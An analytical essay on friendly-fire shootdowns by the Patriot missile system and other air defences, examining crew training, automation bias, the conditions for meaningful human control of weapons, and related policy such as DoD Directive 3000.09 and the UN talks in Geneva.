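The comparison shows that the US Army was unusual, but it isn't enough to show that its crews were worse. The Israeli total includes general officer training, and air traffic controllers do a different job. Hawley and colleagues concede that neither organisation necessarily has the right answer, and they give no error rates for Israeli crews. How people spend their training time also matters a lot. Israeli trainees kept taking hands-on exams after they qualified, and anyone who failed one was automatically removed from alert duty. The controllers' academy had about two instructors for every student, one to coach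 and the other to check skills.

Beginners also have trouble learning on an automated weapon. With manual equipment, they can start with simple tasks and work up to harder ones, but Patriot did much of the work for them from the first day. Hawley and colleagues borrow the psychologist Gary Klein's explanation that machines filtering information for their users hide the details a novice would learn from. A trainee who saw only a missile symbol would not find out which combinations of speed, height and course usually belong to a missile. Klein also thought that such machines make beginners passive, so they stop looking for information themselves. This explanation is plausible, but Hawley and colleagues left open whether Patriot operators should first learn on something less automated.

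Army Patriot crews qualified by passing a series of numbered exercises, and the entry standard was called Table VIII. According to Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, this was the standard the Army's board of inquiry meant when it complained of crews "trained to such a limited standard". Several experts they interviewed likened it to a "learners permit". A crew qualified to that standard could cope when things were what they appeared to be, but the Tornado and the F/A-18 were not.

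Hawley found in his review of the incidents that the Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in both the battery's control station and the battalion command post. This left little chance that someone senior at the next console would catch a beginner's mistake. It also left beginners with few experts to learn from.

Crew members then changed jobs quickly. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley described Patriot units as "very turbulent places personnelwise" and said that the Army's personnel system made it hard to keep crews in one job until they were competent at it. His team observed this from 2004 onwards, when two wars were adding to the turnover, so turnover may have been lower before the invasion. But he blamed much of it on the personnel system's normal workings, and in 2017 he wrote that crews still did not stay in hands-on roles long enough.

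### Practice at the wrong task

Patriot crews practised often and seriously, but the Army board complained that their "rote drills" had them practising the wrong thing. Hawley and colleagues explain that the Army taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to set up the equipment or pack it for a move. Those jobs have a fixed order of steps, and an instructor can time each step and count the errors. In an air battle, the next step depends on what the crew sees, and there may be several good ways to reach the same result.

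The Army's tests had the same flaw. A trainee could meet the standard for each task and still be "clueless" about the job as a whole. Units judged their readiness by these tests, so good results encouraged crews and commanders to think they were prepared for combat. Klein and his colleague Linda Pierce called it "experiosclerosis" when people believe they are experts because they have mastered the routines.

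Hawley's team also saw units running simulated battles without an expert to watch and explain mistakes. A trainee who wrongly shoots down a simulated aircraft needs to know which clue he missed. If he hears only that he was wrong, he learns little and may just get faster at repeating the error.

Training for the wrong task is the best-supported explanation for the Patriot crews' lack of skill. Almost everything known about short assignments comes from Hawley, who had been warning about Patriot's automation since 1992. But the RAF Board of Inquiry separately criticised what the Army taught its crews, and the Defense Science Board asked for training with confusing situations and surprises. The Army's briefing on atrophied skills also supports the training explanation, because it attributes the atrophy to 12 years of concentrating on one kind of target.

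Battery Alpha's soldiers apparently had the same kind of training as everyone else, but they had more time, which may be why they held their fire on 2 April. Their decision is therefore only weak evidence against the importance of skill. Hawley and Mares describe research by Klein in which experts under pressure recognise a pattern they have met before and recall what to do about it, rather than listing and comparing options. A less skilled crew may reach the same answer by working through the data, if it has enough time. If so, poor training would do the most damage in the shortest engagements. But even experts can only recognise patterns they have met before, and false missile tracks were new to the crews in Kuwait.

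### What a simulator can teach

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion was to let operators run the process by hand for a short part of every shift. A Patriot crew cannot fire at real air traffic for practice, so it has to use a simulator.

Simulators work well for faults the trainer understands. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach how a process normally behaves, and that only fast, accurate reactions require a close copy of the real equipment. Still pictures can teach people to recognise some faults, but not faults that show up as a change over time. A still picture of the Patriot display on the night the Tornado was shot down would have shown a missile symbol, and a trainee would have had to watch the track move to learn to doubt it.

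Instructors can't program a fault into a training simulation if nobody knows it exists, and they may not understand a known fault well enough to reproduce it. Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait had this second problem with the false missile tracks. Hawley and colleagues add a third difficulty, from the engineer Jens Rasmussen. Repeating a surprise in training makes it routine, so people learn to spot that fault without becoming more alert to others like it. Hawley's team estimated that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because the trainees recognise it and play to win.

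A simulator can still give operators some practice at being surprised, because the trainer can plan events that are new to the trainee. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems with the information available, rather than a fixed response to each fault. A Patriot crew, for example, might learn to compare a track's speed with its label, or to look for information that doesn't depend on the battery's own radar. Bainbridge saw another irony in training operators to follow written instructions and then relying on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

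After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its courses and taught crews how to question a classification. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had never seen in training.

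## When is human control of a weapon only nominal?

A crew that has never learned to question its computer will usually let the computer decide. After 35 years of work on Patriot, Hawley concluded that an automated weapon in the hands of a badly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system".

Human control of a weapon is nominal when a person has formal authority over a decision but lacks the time, information, skill or means to change it. American policy was supposed to prevent this. By Hawley's account, Patriot was required for roughly 20 years to operate under "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined the phrase, and it had little effect on how the Army developed or used its air defences. Officials and developers confidently declared the requirement met, even if that meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

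### Five conditions

Control over a shot is real if the operator is likely to stop it when the machine is wrong. For that he needs five things:

- **Time.** He can reach a decision before the weapon fires.
- **Independent information.** He has evidence about the target that the machine has not already used.
- **Competence.** He knows what the evidence means and how the machine tends to fail.
- **Authority.** He may refuse, in practice as well as on paper.
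- **A means to stop the weapon.** The control works, and he understands what it will do.

An operator must meet all five of these conditions to stop a wrongful shot. If he has an 80% chance of meeting each one, given that he has met those before it, his chance of stopping the shot is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If any condition is missing, his chance is zero, however well he meets the others. Longer training, for example, does little for a crew whose only evidence is the machine's own symbol.

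In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air defence systems, Bode and Watts propose a similar but shorter list. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the system's decisions and abort an attack. Bode and Watts discuss lack of time as an obstacle to all this, but it should be a separate item because better training or displays can only partly make up for it.

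### The crews of 2003

If the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, as the RAF Board said, rather than ten seconds, as Hawley said, they had time to watch the track's speed and path, but probably not to identify it over a relayed radio link. The forward battery's crew clearly had too little time on 2 April.

Neither crew had much independent information, since nearly everything they could consult came from Patriot's own radars and IFF equipment.

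Competence was weak in both cases. The crew that shot down the Tornado had not learned to spot false alarms. Scharre, in a later book cited by Bode and Watts, describes the person who made the decision as a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. On 2 April, if Hawley is right, the more serious weakness was that the tactical director did not fully understand which mode the batteries were in.

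Both crews had the authority to hold fire. Battery Alpha's officers used that authority on 2 April, when they held fire despite orders to launch. The pressure on the crew that fired on the Tornado came from doctrine, which called for engaging early.

The crew that shot down the Tornado could also have stopped the weapon by withholding approval, if it was in a mode that required their approval. On 2 April, the crew could prevent a launch by keeping the launchers on standby, but the director ordered them out of standby without realising what his order would do. An operator could still abort the interceptors in flight, but they reached White's aircraft within seconds.

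The two shootdowns therefore call for different fixes. Requiring human approval would not have helped the Tornado, because the weapon's crew apparently had to approve the shot and did. It probably would have helped White, although someone might have approved the shot a few seconds later.

### Consent and veto

Bode and Watts use a five-level scale of human control based on the work of the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, people deliberate about each target before they attack. At the second, they choose from a list that a computer suggests. At the third, the computer selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the computer selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it. At the fifth, nobody is involved. Patriot's semi-automatic mode belongs at the third level and its automatic mode at the fourth.

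An operator who does nothing in semi-automatic mode prevents the shot, so Bode and Watts are not literally right that consent can become a veto when a system works at machine speed. But their claim describes quite well a crew that habitually approves shots unless it sees a reason to object. Suppose an operator has time to judge only half of all tracks. When he does, he catches 60% of the machine's errors and never rejects a real missile.

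| Arrangement (invented figures) | Wrongful shots per 100 false alarms | Missiles let through per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Veto: the system fires unless he objects | 70 | 0 |
| Consent: he presses the button unless he sees a reason not to | 70 | 0 |
| Consent: he presses the button only when he is satisfied | 20 | 50 |

The first two arrangements give identical results. A required button press changes the outcome only if the operator is willing to hold fire on tracks he has not had time to examine, and in this example that lets through half of the real missiles. The Army's training amounted to the second arrangement, and a crew trained that way can press the button without ever judging whether the track is a missile. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, quoted by Bode and Watts, argue that a person who presses a fire button "without cognitive clarity or awareness" does not have substantive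 human control.

A consent rule can also stop a crew from firing in time. After White's death the Air Force reserved the decision to fire for itself, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. He points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot "out of the fight". When there is no time to judge, the machine decides under a veto rule and nobody fires under a consent rule, so someone has to choose between these outcomes before the battle.

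### What the written standards require

A 1980s US law cited as background to "positive human control" may never have applied to Patriot. It required an "affirmative human decision" before certain missile defences could fire. Hawley refers to the law, as do Bode and Watts, who treat it as covering Patriot. But the wording that Hawley reproduces applies to strategic defences that attack ballistic missiles early in their flight, and Patriot intercepts shorter-range missiles near the end of theirs.

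The main American rule today is the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023). Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, and the defence website War on the Rocks points out that it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon.

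The phrase "appropriate" levels of judgement comes from the 2012 version of the directive, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify it. The vagueness is deliberate. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level of judgement varies with the environment in which a weapon operates. That is partly reasonable, since a torpedo in an empty sea needs less watching than a missile battery beside an air route. But a standard that varies with circumstances needs a way to tell when a unit has failed to meet it, and "appropriate" doesn't provide one.

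Other parts of the directive are more concrete. A weapon's controls must clearly indicate what the operator has to do and what the system will do by itself. A control station that did this might have warned the tactical director on 2 April that readying the launchers would start an engagement. The controls must also show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have trained on the system and make sure that operators and commanders understand its limitations under realistic conditions. These requirements cover competence and the means to stop a weapon, but they set no minimum time for a decision and do not require the operator to have evidence from outside the weapon.

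The directive also treats air defence more leniently than other autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. Supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and if their intended targets are equipment. A Patriot battery that guards a base against ballistic missiles in automatic mode seems to fit this description. The exemption depends on the intended target, and in 2003 both crews thought they were dealing with missiles.

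This text may change. Just Security reports that a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, as part of a push to speed up military use of AI.

Britain's promise of human control depends on how it defines autonomy. In 2013 its government promised that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control", and it later stated that it had no fully autonomous weapons. But its military doctrine defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher-level intent", a threshold that critics cited by Bode and Watts called futuristic and unrealisable. Under that definition, Britain could buy any weapon on the market without breaking its promise.

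Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. Bode and Watts find three elements in later attempts to define it:

- limits built into the weapon, such as the types of target it can attack;
- limits on where and for how long a unit uses it;
- an operator who understands the weapon and can intervene.

The organisations that proposed these elements did not rank them. Bode and Watts consider the operator's role decisive, because it concerns the particular target at the moment of attack.

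Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, has argued instead for spreading human control across planning and targeting, so that less depends on the last person before the launch. War on the Rocks similarly emphasises the judgement of those who authorise force before a unit deploys the weapon. It objects that talk of people in or on "the loop" implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, since an artillery crew cannot call back a shell.

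The Tornado case largely supports this view. Planners were responsible for several of the factors the RAF Board listed, such as the classification criteria and the routing of aircraft, and they had far longer than a minute to get them right. If they had done so, the crew might never have seen the false symbol.

But planners decide about kinds of target and cannot see the track that later appears on the screen. Their decisions also go out of date. Just Security describes a hypothetical commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the commander's decision still covers hunting them down one at a time. Good planning can reduce the number of wrong symbols that reach an operator, but somebody still has to judge the ones that do. If the operator can't judge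 them, the military is relying on its planning alone and shouldn't count the operator as a second safeguard.

### A standard set by practice

While diplomats have debated these phrases, armed forces have kept using automated air defences, which at least 89 militaries have. Bode and Watts argue that this practice has already lowered the standard for human control. As operators turned into supervisors, their role became both "minimal" and "impossibly complex". After accidents, governments adjusted procedures but did not reconsider whether to keep adding automation. In their view, the result is an unspoken norm that giving a person a few seconds to object counts as human control.

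*Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2021) lists reaction times of six seconds for the French Crotale missile system and five to six for Goalkeeper, a Dutch gun that protects ships. It describes the Crotale operator's role as a "time-restricted veto". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has nevertheless treated such systems as acceptable, on the grounds that they shoot at munitions, work within tight limits and let a person override them. Bode and Watts reply that the override failed in the accidents they studied.

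They make a good case that the operator's role has shrunk, but a weaker one that the general standard has fallen. Their catalogue covers 28 systems and relies on public material, including manufacturers' marketing, which often exaggerates how autonomous a product is. They also acknowledge not knowing the rules under which crews use these weapons. The five incidents they examined in depth were all failures, so those cases cannot show how often operators stopped a wrongful shot. A government may accept that an operator has only six seconds to veto a gun's fire at incoming missiles, because it has no alternative, and still not accept the same limit for a weapon that targets people.

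The exemption in the American directive is firmer evidence for their claim, because the government put in writing that supervised defensive weapons need less scrutiny than other autonomous weapons. They must still meet the requirement for "appropriate" human judgement.

### Who takes the blame

Nominal control also affects who is held responsible afterwards. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it by taking the blame.

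The Army's board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18C case because it believed there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the engagement. Hawley considered this an obvious example of hindsight bias, in which people who know how an event turned out overestimate how clear the situation was at the time. He thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do, encouraged by their commanders and a widespread belief that the system was reliable. He also doubted that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

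Hawley's argument is more convincing, at least about the seconds after launch. The board faulted the director for the period in which he had the least time and, as far as anyone has reported, no new source of information. The order to ready the launchers is easier to criticise, because the director needed to know only the state of his own batteries to predict its effect, and US Central Command found that soldiers had broken the procedures for obtaining launch status. Hawley's defence that crews followed their training also fits the Tornado crew better than this order, since nobody had trained the director to overlook which mode his batteries were in. Central Command apparently did not act on the recommendation, since its spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

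A fairer way to assign responsibility may be to ask who could have supplied whichever of the five conditions was missing. In the Tornado case, that would be those who sent a battery into action without its communications equipment, those who set the classification criteria and those who designed the training. An operator who has all five conditions and approves a shot without looking is still to blame.

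### Approving a computer's list of targets

In air defence, the speed of the incoming missile limits the time for a decision. Militaries now also use computers to suggest targets on the ground, where people often don't have to decide so quickly.

The best-known allegations come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, an outlet run by Israelis and Palestinians, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to confirm the person was a man. According to the report, the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

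The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute. The accounts of six people with direct experience are substantial evidence that some officers worked this way, but they can't establish how common it was. The official statement describes what the rules required, and officers may not have followed them.

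If the 20-second account is accurate, human control was nominal for those targets, even though a person approved every one. Checking whether the target is a man can catch only cases where the computer picked a woman, not cases where it picked a male civilian. The officers would have had the authority and means to stop the attack, but would have used no information relevant to the most likely mistake.

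The shortage of time would also have been a choice. If a system nominates 30,000 people, one officer who spends 20 seconds on each can get through the list in 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. At 20 minutes each, the same list would take 60 officers a month. An army at war may not want to spare 60 officers, and some targets would move in the meantime, but it doesn't have to decide within seconds, as it would with an incoming missile.

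The war in Iran may raise the same issue. Just Security writes that AI was automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon is aimed and fired, but it does not report how long people took to approve the results. Directive 3000.09 fits such cases poorly because it regulates weapon systems, and a program that compiles a list of targets may not count as one.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. Support for new rules was broad before the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with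 a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries wanted to finish a draft in 2027. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published a count of the governments that wanted legally binding rules, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments gave experts two years to draft a text on autonomous weapons and left open whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. The ICRC reports that its president told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon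 should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

The experts will have to define such control. If their text requires only that a person be able to approve or override an attack, the Patriot batteries of 2003 would have complied on both nights.

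## Was the supervisory role really to blame?

Several of the eight factors the RAF Board listed for the Tornado have little to do with supervising a machine. They suggest simpler explanations, such as a broken IFF set, overly broad classification criteria, rules that let a frightened crew shoot, or a missing data link. Someone who favours one of these could argue that a crew doing everything by hand would have fired too. One way to test each explanation is to ask whether the Tornado would have landed if only that factor had been different.

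### One change at a time

The RAF Board believed that a valid Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the Tornado's classification as a missile and the launch, so a working IFF set would almost certainly have saved the aircraft. There were also chances to find the fault earlier. McCarthy notes that a British Rapier missile unit regularly queried aircraft just after take-off, but it neither reported the Tornado nor logged a fault, and the reason is unknown. There is no sign that anyone else noticed during the mission that the aircraft was not replying to IFF queries.

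Narrower classification criteria would probably have saved the Tornado as well. If the criteria had covered only the anti-radiation missiles Iraq was known to have, the computer would probably have shown the descending jet as an unidentified aircraft. The battery had no assigned role against aircraft, so its crew would have had much less reason to fire. But the exact criteria are not public, so outsiders can't check whether the Tornado's dive would still have matched narrower ones. McCarthy also warns against making the criteria so narrow that the system overlooks real missiles.

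Stricter rules of engagement would have worked if the crew had obeyed them. If the crew had needed permission from battalion headquarters to fire at an anti-radiation missile, permission would probably not have come in time, because the only link was a slow radio relay, and the Tornado would have landed. But the rule would also have blocked a shot at a real missile.

The missing data link is harder to judge. The RAF Board thought a fuller air picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft, and McCarthy notes that the link would normally also have carried IFF codes and information about local threats. The battery was near its battalion's headquarters at Camp Doha in Kuwait. Commanders knew that the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, but let it operate anyway to protect the troops stationed there. A link would probably have helped, but the batteries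 involved on 2 April were connected to their command post, and that connection helped to spread a false identification.

The remaining explanation is ordinary human error under threat. People who believe a missile is heading for them tend to shoot, whether the warning came from a computer, a radio call or their own eyes. A calmer crew that waited would probably have seen the track reclassified, so this explanation passes the test too. But it is incomplete, because the crew feared a missile only after the computer had displayed one.

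The same test should apply to the supervisory role. If the crew had tracked and identified everything by hand, they would have seen a fast object descending towards them that did not answer IFF, but no symbol would have labelled it a missile. They would have had to think of that themselves, while watching for a different kind of missile. A launch seems less likely, though nobody knows how a manual crew would have acted, and such a crew might have been too slow to stop a real attack. A smaller change would have been to keep the automation and train the crew to check a track's flight data before believing its label. That might have saved the Tornado if the crew had a minute to check, but probably not if they had ten seconds.

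When an accident happens only if several things go wrong together, removing any one of them prevents it, so nearly every explanation passes that test. Suppose that IFF fails on one flight in 50, that the computer misclassifies one in 100 of those aircraft as a missile, and that a crew fires at one in four of those. The chance of a shootdown is then 1/50 × 1/100 × 1/4, or one in 20,000 flights. The three inputs are invented, but the result is close to the actual rate in 2003. Making any one of the failures ten times rarer would reduce the risk to one in 200,000, so the arithmetic gives no reason to call one of them the real cause. The calculation also treats the failures as independent, but the missing data link probably made both a wrong classification and a wrong decision more likely.

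### A failure at every level

In his thesis, McCarthy rejects the search for a single cause. He uses STAMP, a method developed by his supervisor, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of an organisation has to keep the level below it within safe limits. To do that, it needs a goal, a way to act, feedback, and an accurate picture of what it controls. In this view, accidents happen most often when that picture is wrong.

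McCarthy examined seven parts of the organisation, from the battery and the aircraft up to the headquarters in Qatar that ran the war. At five of them he identified a mistaken belief, and all five beliefs involved IFF:

- The Patriot crew thought Mode 4 was enough to identify friendly aircraft.
- The Tornado's crew thought their set was working.
- The battalion may have thought that a battery without a data link could still rely on IFF.
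- The RAF wing thought that the cockpit would warn pilots of any fault in flight.
- The headquarters in Qatar thought that a check on the ground was sufficient.

The safeguards were therefore less independent than they looked. Even a more thorough ground check might have missed some errors, because ground crews would presumably have tested a set with the codes they had just loaded. A set can pass such a test even if the codes are wrong.

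The chain of command was divided too. The air headquarters in Saudi Arabia was responsible for tactical control of all air defences, but the Patriot batteries at Camp Doha came under the land headquarters. Although each headquarters had liaison officers, the air headquarters' speed and height procedures for approaching Ali Al Salem did not account for the batteries' locations.

In this analysis, the crew's trust in the computer is one weakness among many. But McCarthy recommends training crews to judge a track independently of the computer's classification, so he accepts that it mattered. His list of beliefs also suggests that the Patriot crew were not the only people relying on automatic equipment that could fail without warning. Counting all of this as support for the supervisory explanation would stretch "supervision" to cover every use of equipment that people don't constantly check.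 The explanation would then fit almost any modern accident and wouldn't help much to explain Patriot in particular.

The thesis is limited evidence of what caused the accident. McCarthy's facts come from the published reports of the RAF Board and the Defense Science Board, and he concedes that they do not explain why the air and land commands failed to coordinate. He also applies the method to only one flight, which ended in the accident. The Tornado was the only RAF aircraft lost in the war, so many other flights landed safely under the same commands and much the same procedures. A search for weaknesses at each level will usually find some, but it can't show which were unusual that night.

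### Shootdowns without a wrong label

People also shoot down friendly and civilian aircraft when no computer has called them hostile. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had flown close to look at the helicopters and mistook them for Soviet-built Iraqi Hinds. Their IFF queries had not identified the helicopters as friendly, partly because the Army crews were using the wrong code for that area. Controllers in a radar aircraft had information about the Black Hawks but did not intervene.

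The pilots were not supervising an automated weapon, and nobody was shooting at them. Yet the accident has much in common with the loss of the Tornado. IFF returned no valid response, the Army and the Air Force had not coordinated their flights properly, and the people about to fire already had an expectation of what they would find. These failures were enough to kill people without a computer's wrong label, which is good evidence for the rival explanations.

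The USS Vincennes's shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, which killed 290 people, is harder to blame on excessive trust in machines. The cruiser was also fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down the airliner, which had taken off about seven minutes earlier. US Navy investigators confirmed from the ship's data that the crew had mistaken the airliner's climb for a descent. An operator had also linked the airliner to a military IFF code that probably came from an aircraft on the ground at the airliner's departure airport.

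If the crew had relied more on their computer, the passengers would probably have lived. Automation bias therefore can't explain Vincennes, and training the crew to be more sceptical of the machine could have made the error more likely. The case does fit a broader problem with supervisory work, because the crew had to work out what was happening from a computer's readings during a battle and, as Cummings argued, the display made this difficult. But the fear of attack and the expectation of a hostile aircraft are at least as good an explanation, and a crew with simpler equipment would have had both.

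Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shows why a stricter rule may not be enough. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit shot down the airliner shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The unit was using Tor, a vehicle-mounted short-range missile system. According to Iran's investigators, the unit had moved and its crew had not realigned the radar, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An aircraft climbing away from the airport appeared to be approaching from another direction. The operator could not reach his command centre and fired without the permission the rules required. Ukraine and Canada rejected the Iranian report as inadequate, so this account may leave out important causes.

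If this account is right, the operator who shot down flight 752 had nearly all the problems of the crew that shot down the Tornado. He expected an attack, had no working link to anyone with a wider view of the situation, and relied on one faulty source. Unlike that crew, he was under a stricter rule that might have saved the Tornado, but he broke it.

### USS Gettysburg

The best-documented recent case also involves a ship. On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit and were rescued. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. A year later the Navy released a 152-page investigation, which Air Force Times and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy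 F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe in detail.

Gettysburg was responsible for the carrier group's air defence, but it had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It reached the Red Sea on 18 December and took no part in planning the air strikes on Yemen's Houthi rebels that the carrier launched three days later. A member of the group's staff told investigators that they "never really got a chance to learn" from joint training.

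The ship's equipment had been deteriorating for weeks. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, failed repeatedly and was down from about 6 until just after 9 that evening. The IFF system intermittently displayed out-of-date information, failed to show replies in Mode 5 (a newer encrypted code), or failed to match replies to the tracks that ships share over their radar network.

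The Houthis responded to the strikes with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Navy expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors. The cruiser was recovering its helicopter and had to reduce its main radar's coverage until shortly before it fired. A radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship, and its operators did not know that the IFF was faulty.

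People on Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the crew took the first for an anti-ship cruise missile. The ship fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT.

At 11:25 a military lawyer on the group's staff saw friendly tracks where the display had previously shown a missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was running the staff's watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ also reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, so other people apparently tried to stop the shooting. The delay probably made no difference to the first jet, because both missiles had left within about a minute. But Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet. The ship did not fire at that jet, though for several minutes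 it had no order from the battle watch captain to hold fire.

Automation seems to have played a different part here than in the Patriot shootdowns. Gettysburg uses Aegis, the same family of computerised combat systems that Vincennes had. But the investigators treated the launch as the captain's decision, and neither news account reports that the computer labelled the jets as missiles or fired by itself. The equipment failed to identify the jets as friendly. The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Navy officers told TWZ that a software defect affecting IFF was not confined to the cruiser, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million fixing problems in Aegis.

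The false belief mattered because a missing reply is weaker evidence of an enemy when the equipment is faulty. Suppose, using invented figures, that one unidentified track in ten is hostile, that enemies never give a valid reply, and that a working system receives one from 95% of friends. If no reply comes, the chance that the track is hostile rises from 10% to 69%. If faults cut the share of friends whose replies are received to 50%, the chance rises to only 18%. If the system receives no replies at all, the chance stays at 10%. An operator who doesn't know about the fault could therefore reason well and still be far too confident that the track is an enemy. The same reasoning applies to the Tornado, although its IFF fault was in the aircraft instead of the interrogator.

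It would be unfair to call the new operators complacent about IFF if nobody had told them about the fault. The captain had more information. The investigators concluded that his decision was wrong given all the information he had, and The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. The investigators also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him recover it. This resembles the loss of situational awareness described in Patriot crews, although Gettysburg's captain had to decide to fire rather than just watch a machine do it.

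*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a short summary by U.S. Fleet Forces Command, gives a simpler explanation. It blames too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, and does not mention the faulty equipment. The investigation itself found the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" but added that people at several levels could have prevented it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the group's accumulated risk. Hodges left his command in January 2025, but The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, so his departure is poor evidence of how much the Navy blamed him.

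### Three jets over Kuwait

People can also suspect automation too quickly. On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean ground-based missiles or fighter jets. In an article warning about AI systems, New Lines Magazine reported a "general consensus" that a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot missile system was responsible.

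Later reports suggested that a pilot had shot down the F-15Es. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single jet may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait. Video discussed in TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* seems to show a short-range air-to-air missile hitting one of the F-15Es.

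If these reports are right, the case resembles the Black Hawks more than the Tornado. But their sources are anonymous, and official confirmation has been slow. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still listed the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire and did not say what caused it.

Another case is too new to classify. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, reports that the US military lost an F-16 on 4 December 2026 because of a targeting error by another American aircraft. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, describe this as a preliminary assessment, which does not explain how the error happened.

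### Patriot and Aegis

Like Patriot, Aegis can fire automatically, but the Navy has traditionally used it differently. In his book on autonomous weapons, Scharre describes how crews prepare rules in advance for what the system may do with each kind of track and how much of the engagement needs a person's approval. The captain decides which rules to activate, and a separate switch can prevent any launch. The Navy reserves the most automatic setting for attacks that would overwhelm human operators. In Scharre's view, Aegis crews use automation to carry out a commander's intentions, while the Patriot units of 2003 had left too much judgement to the machine.

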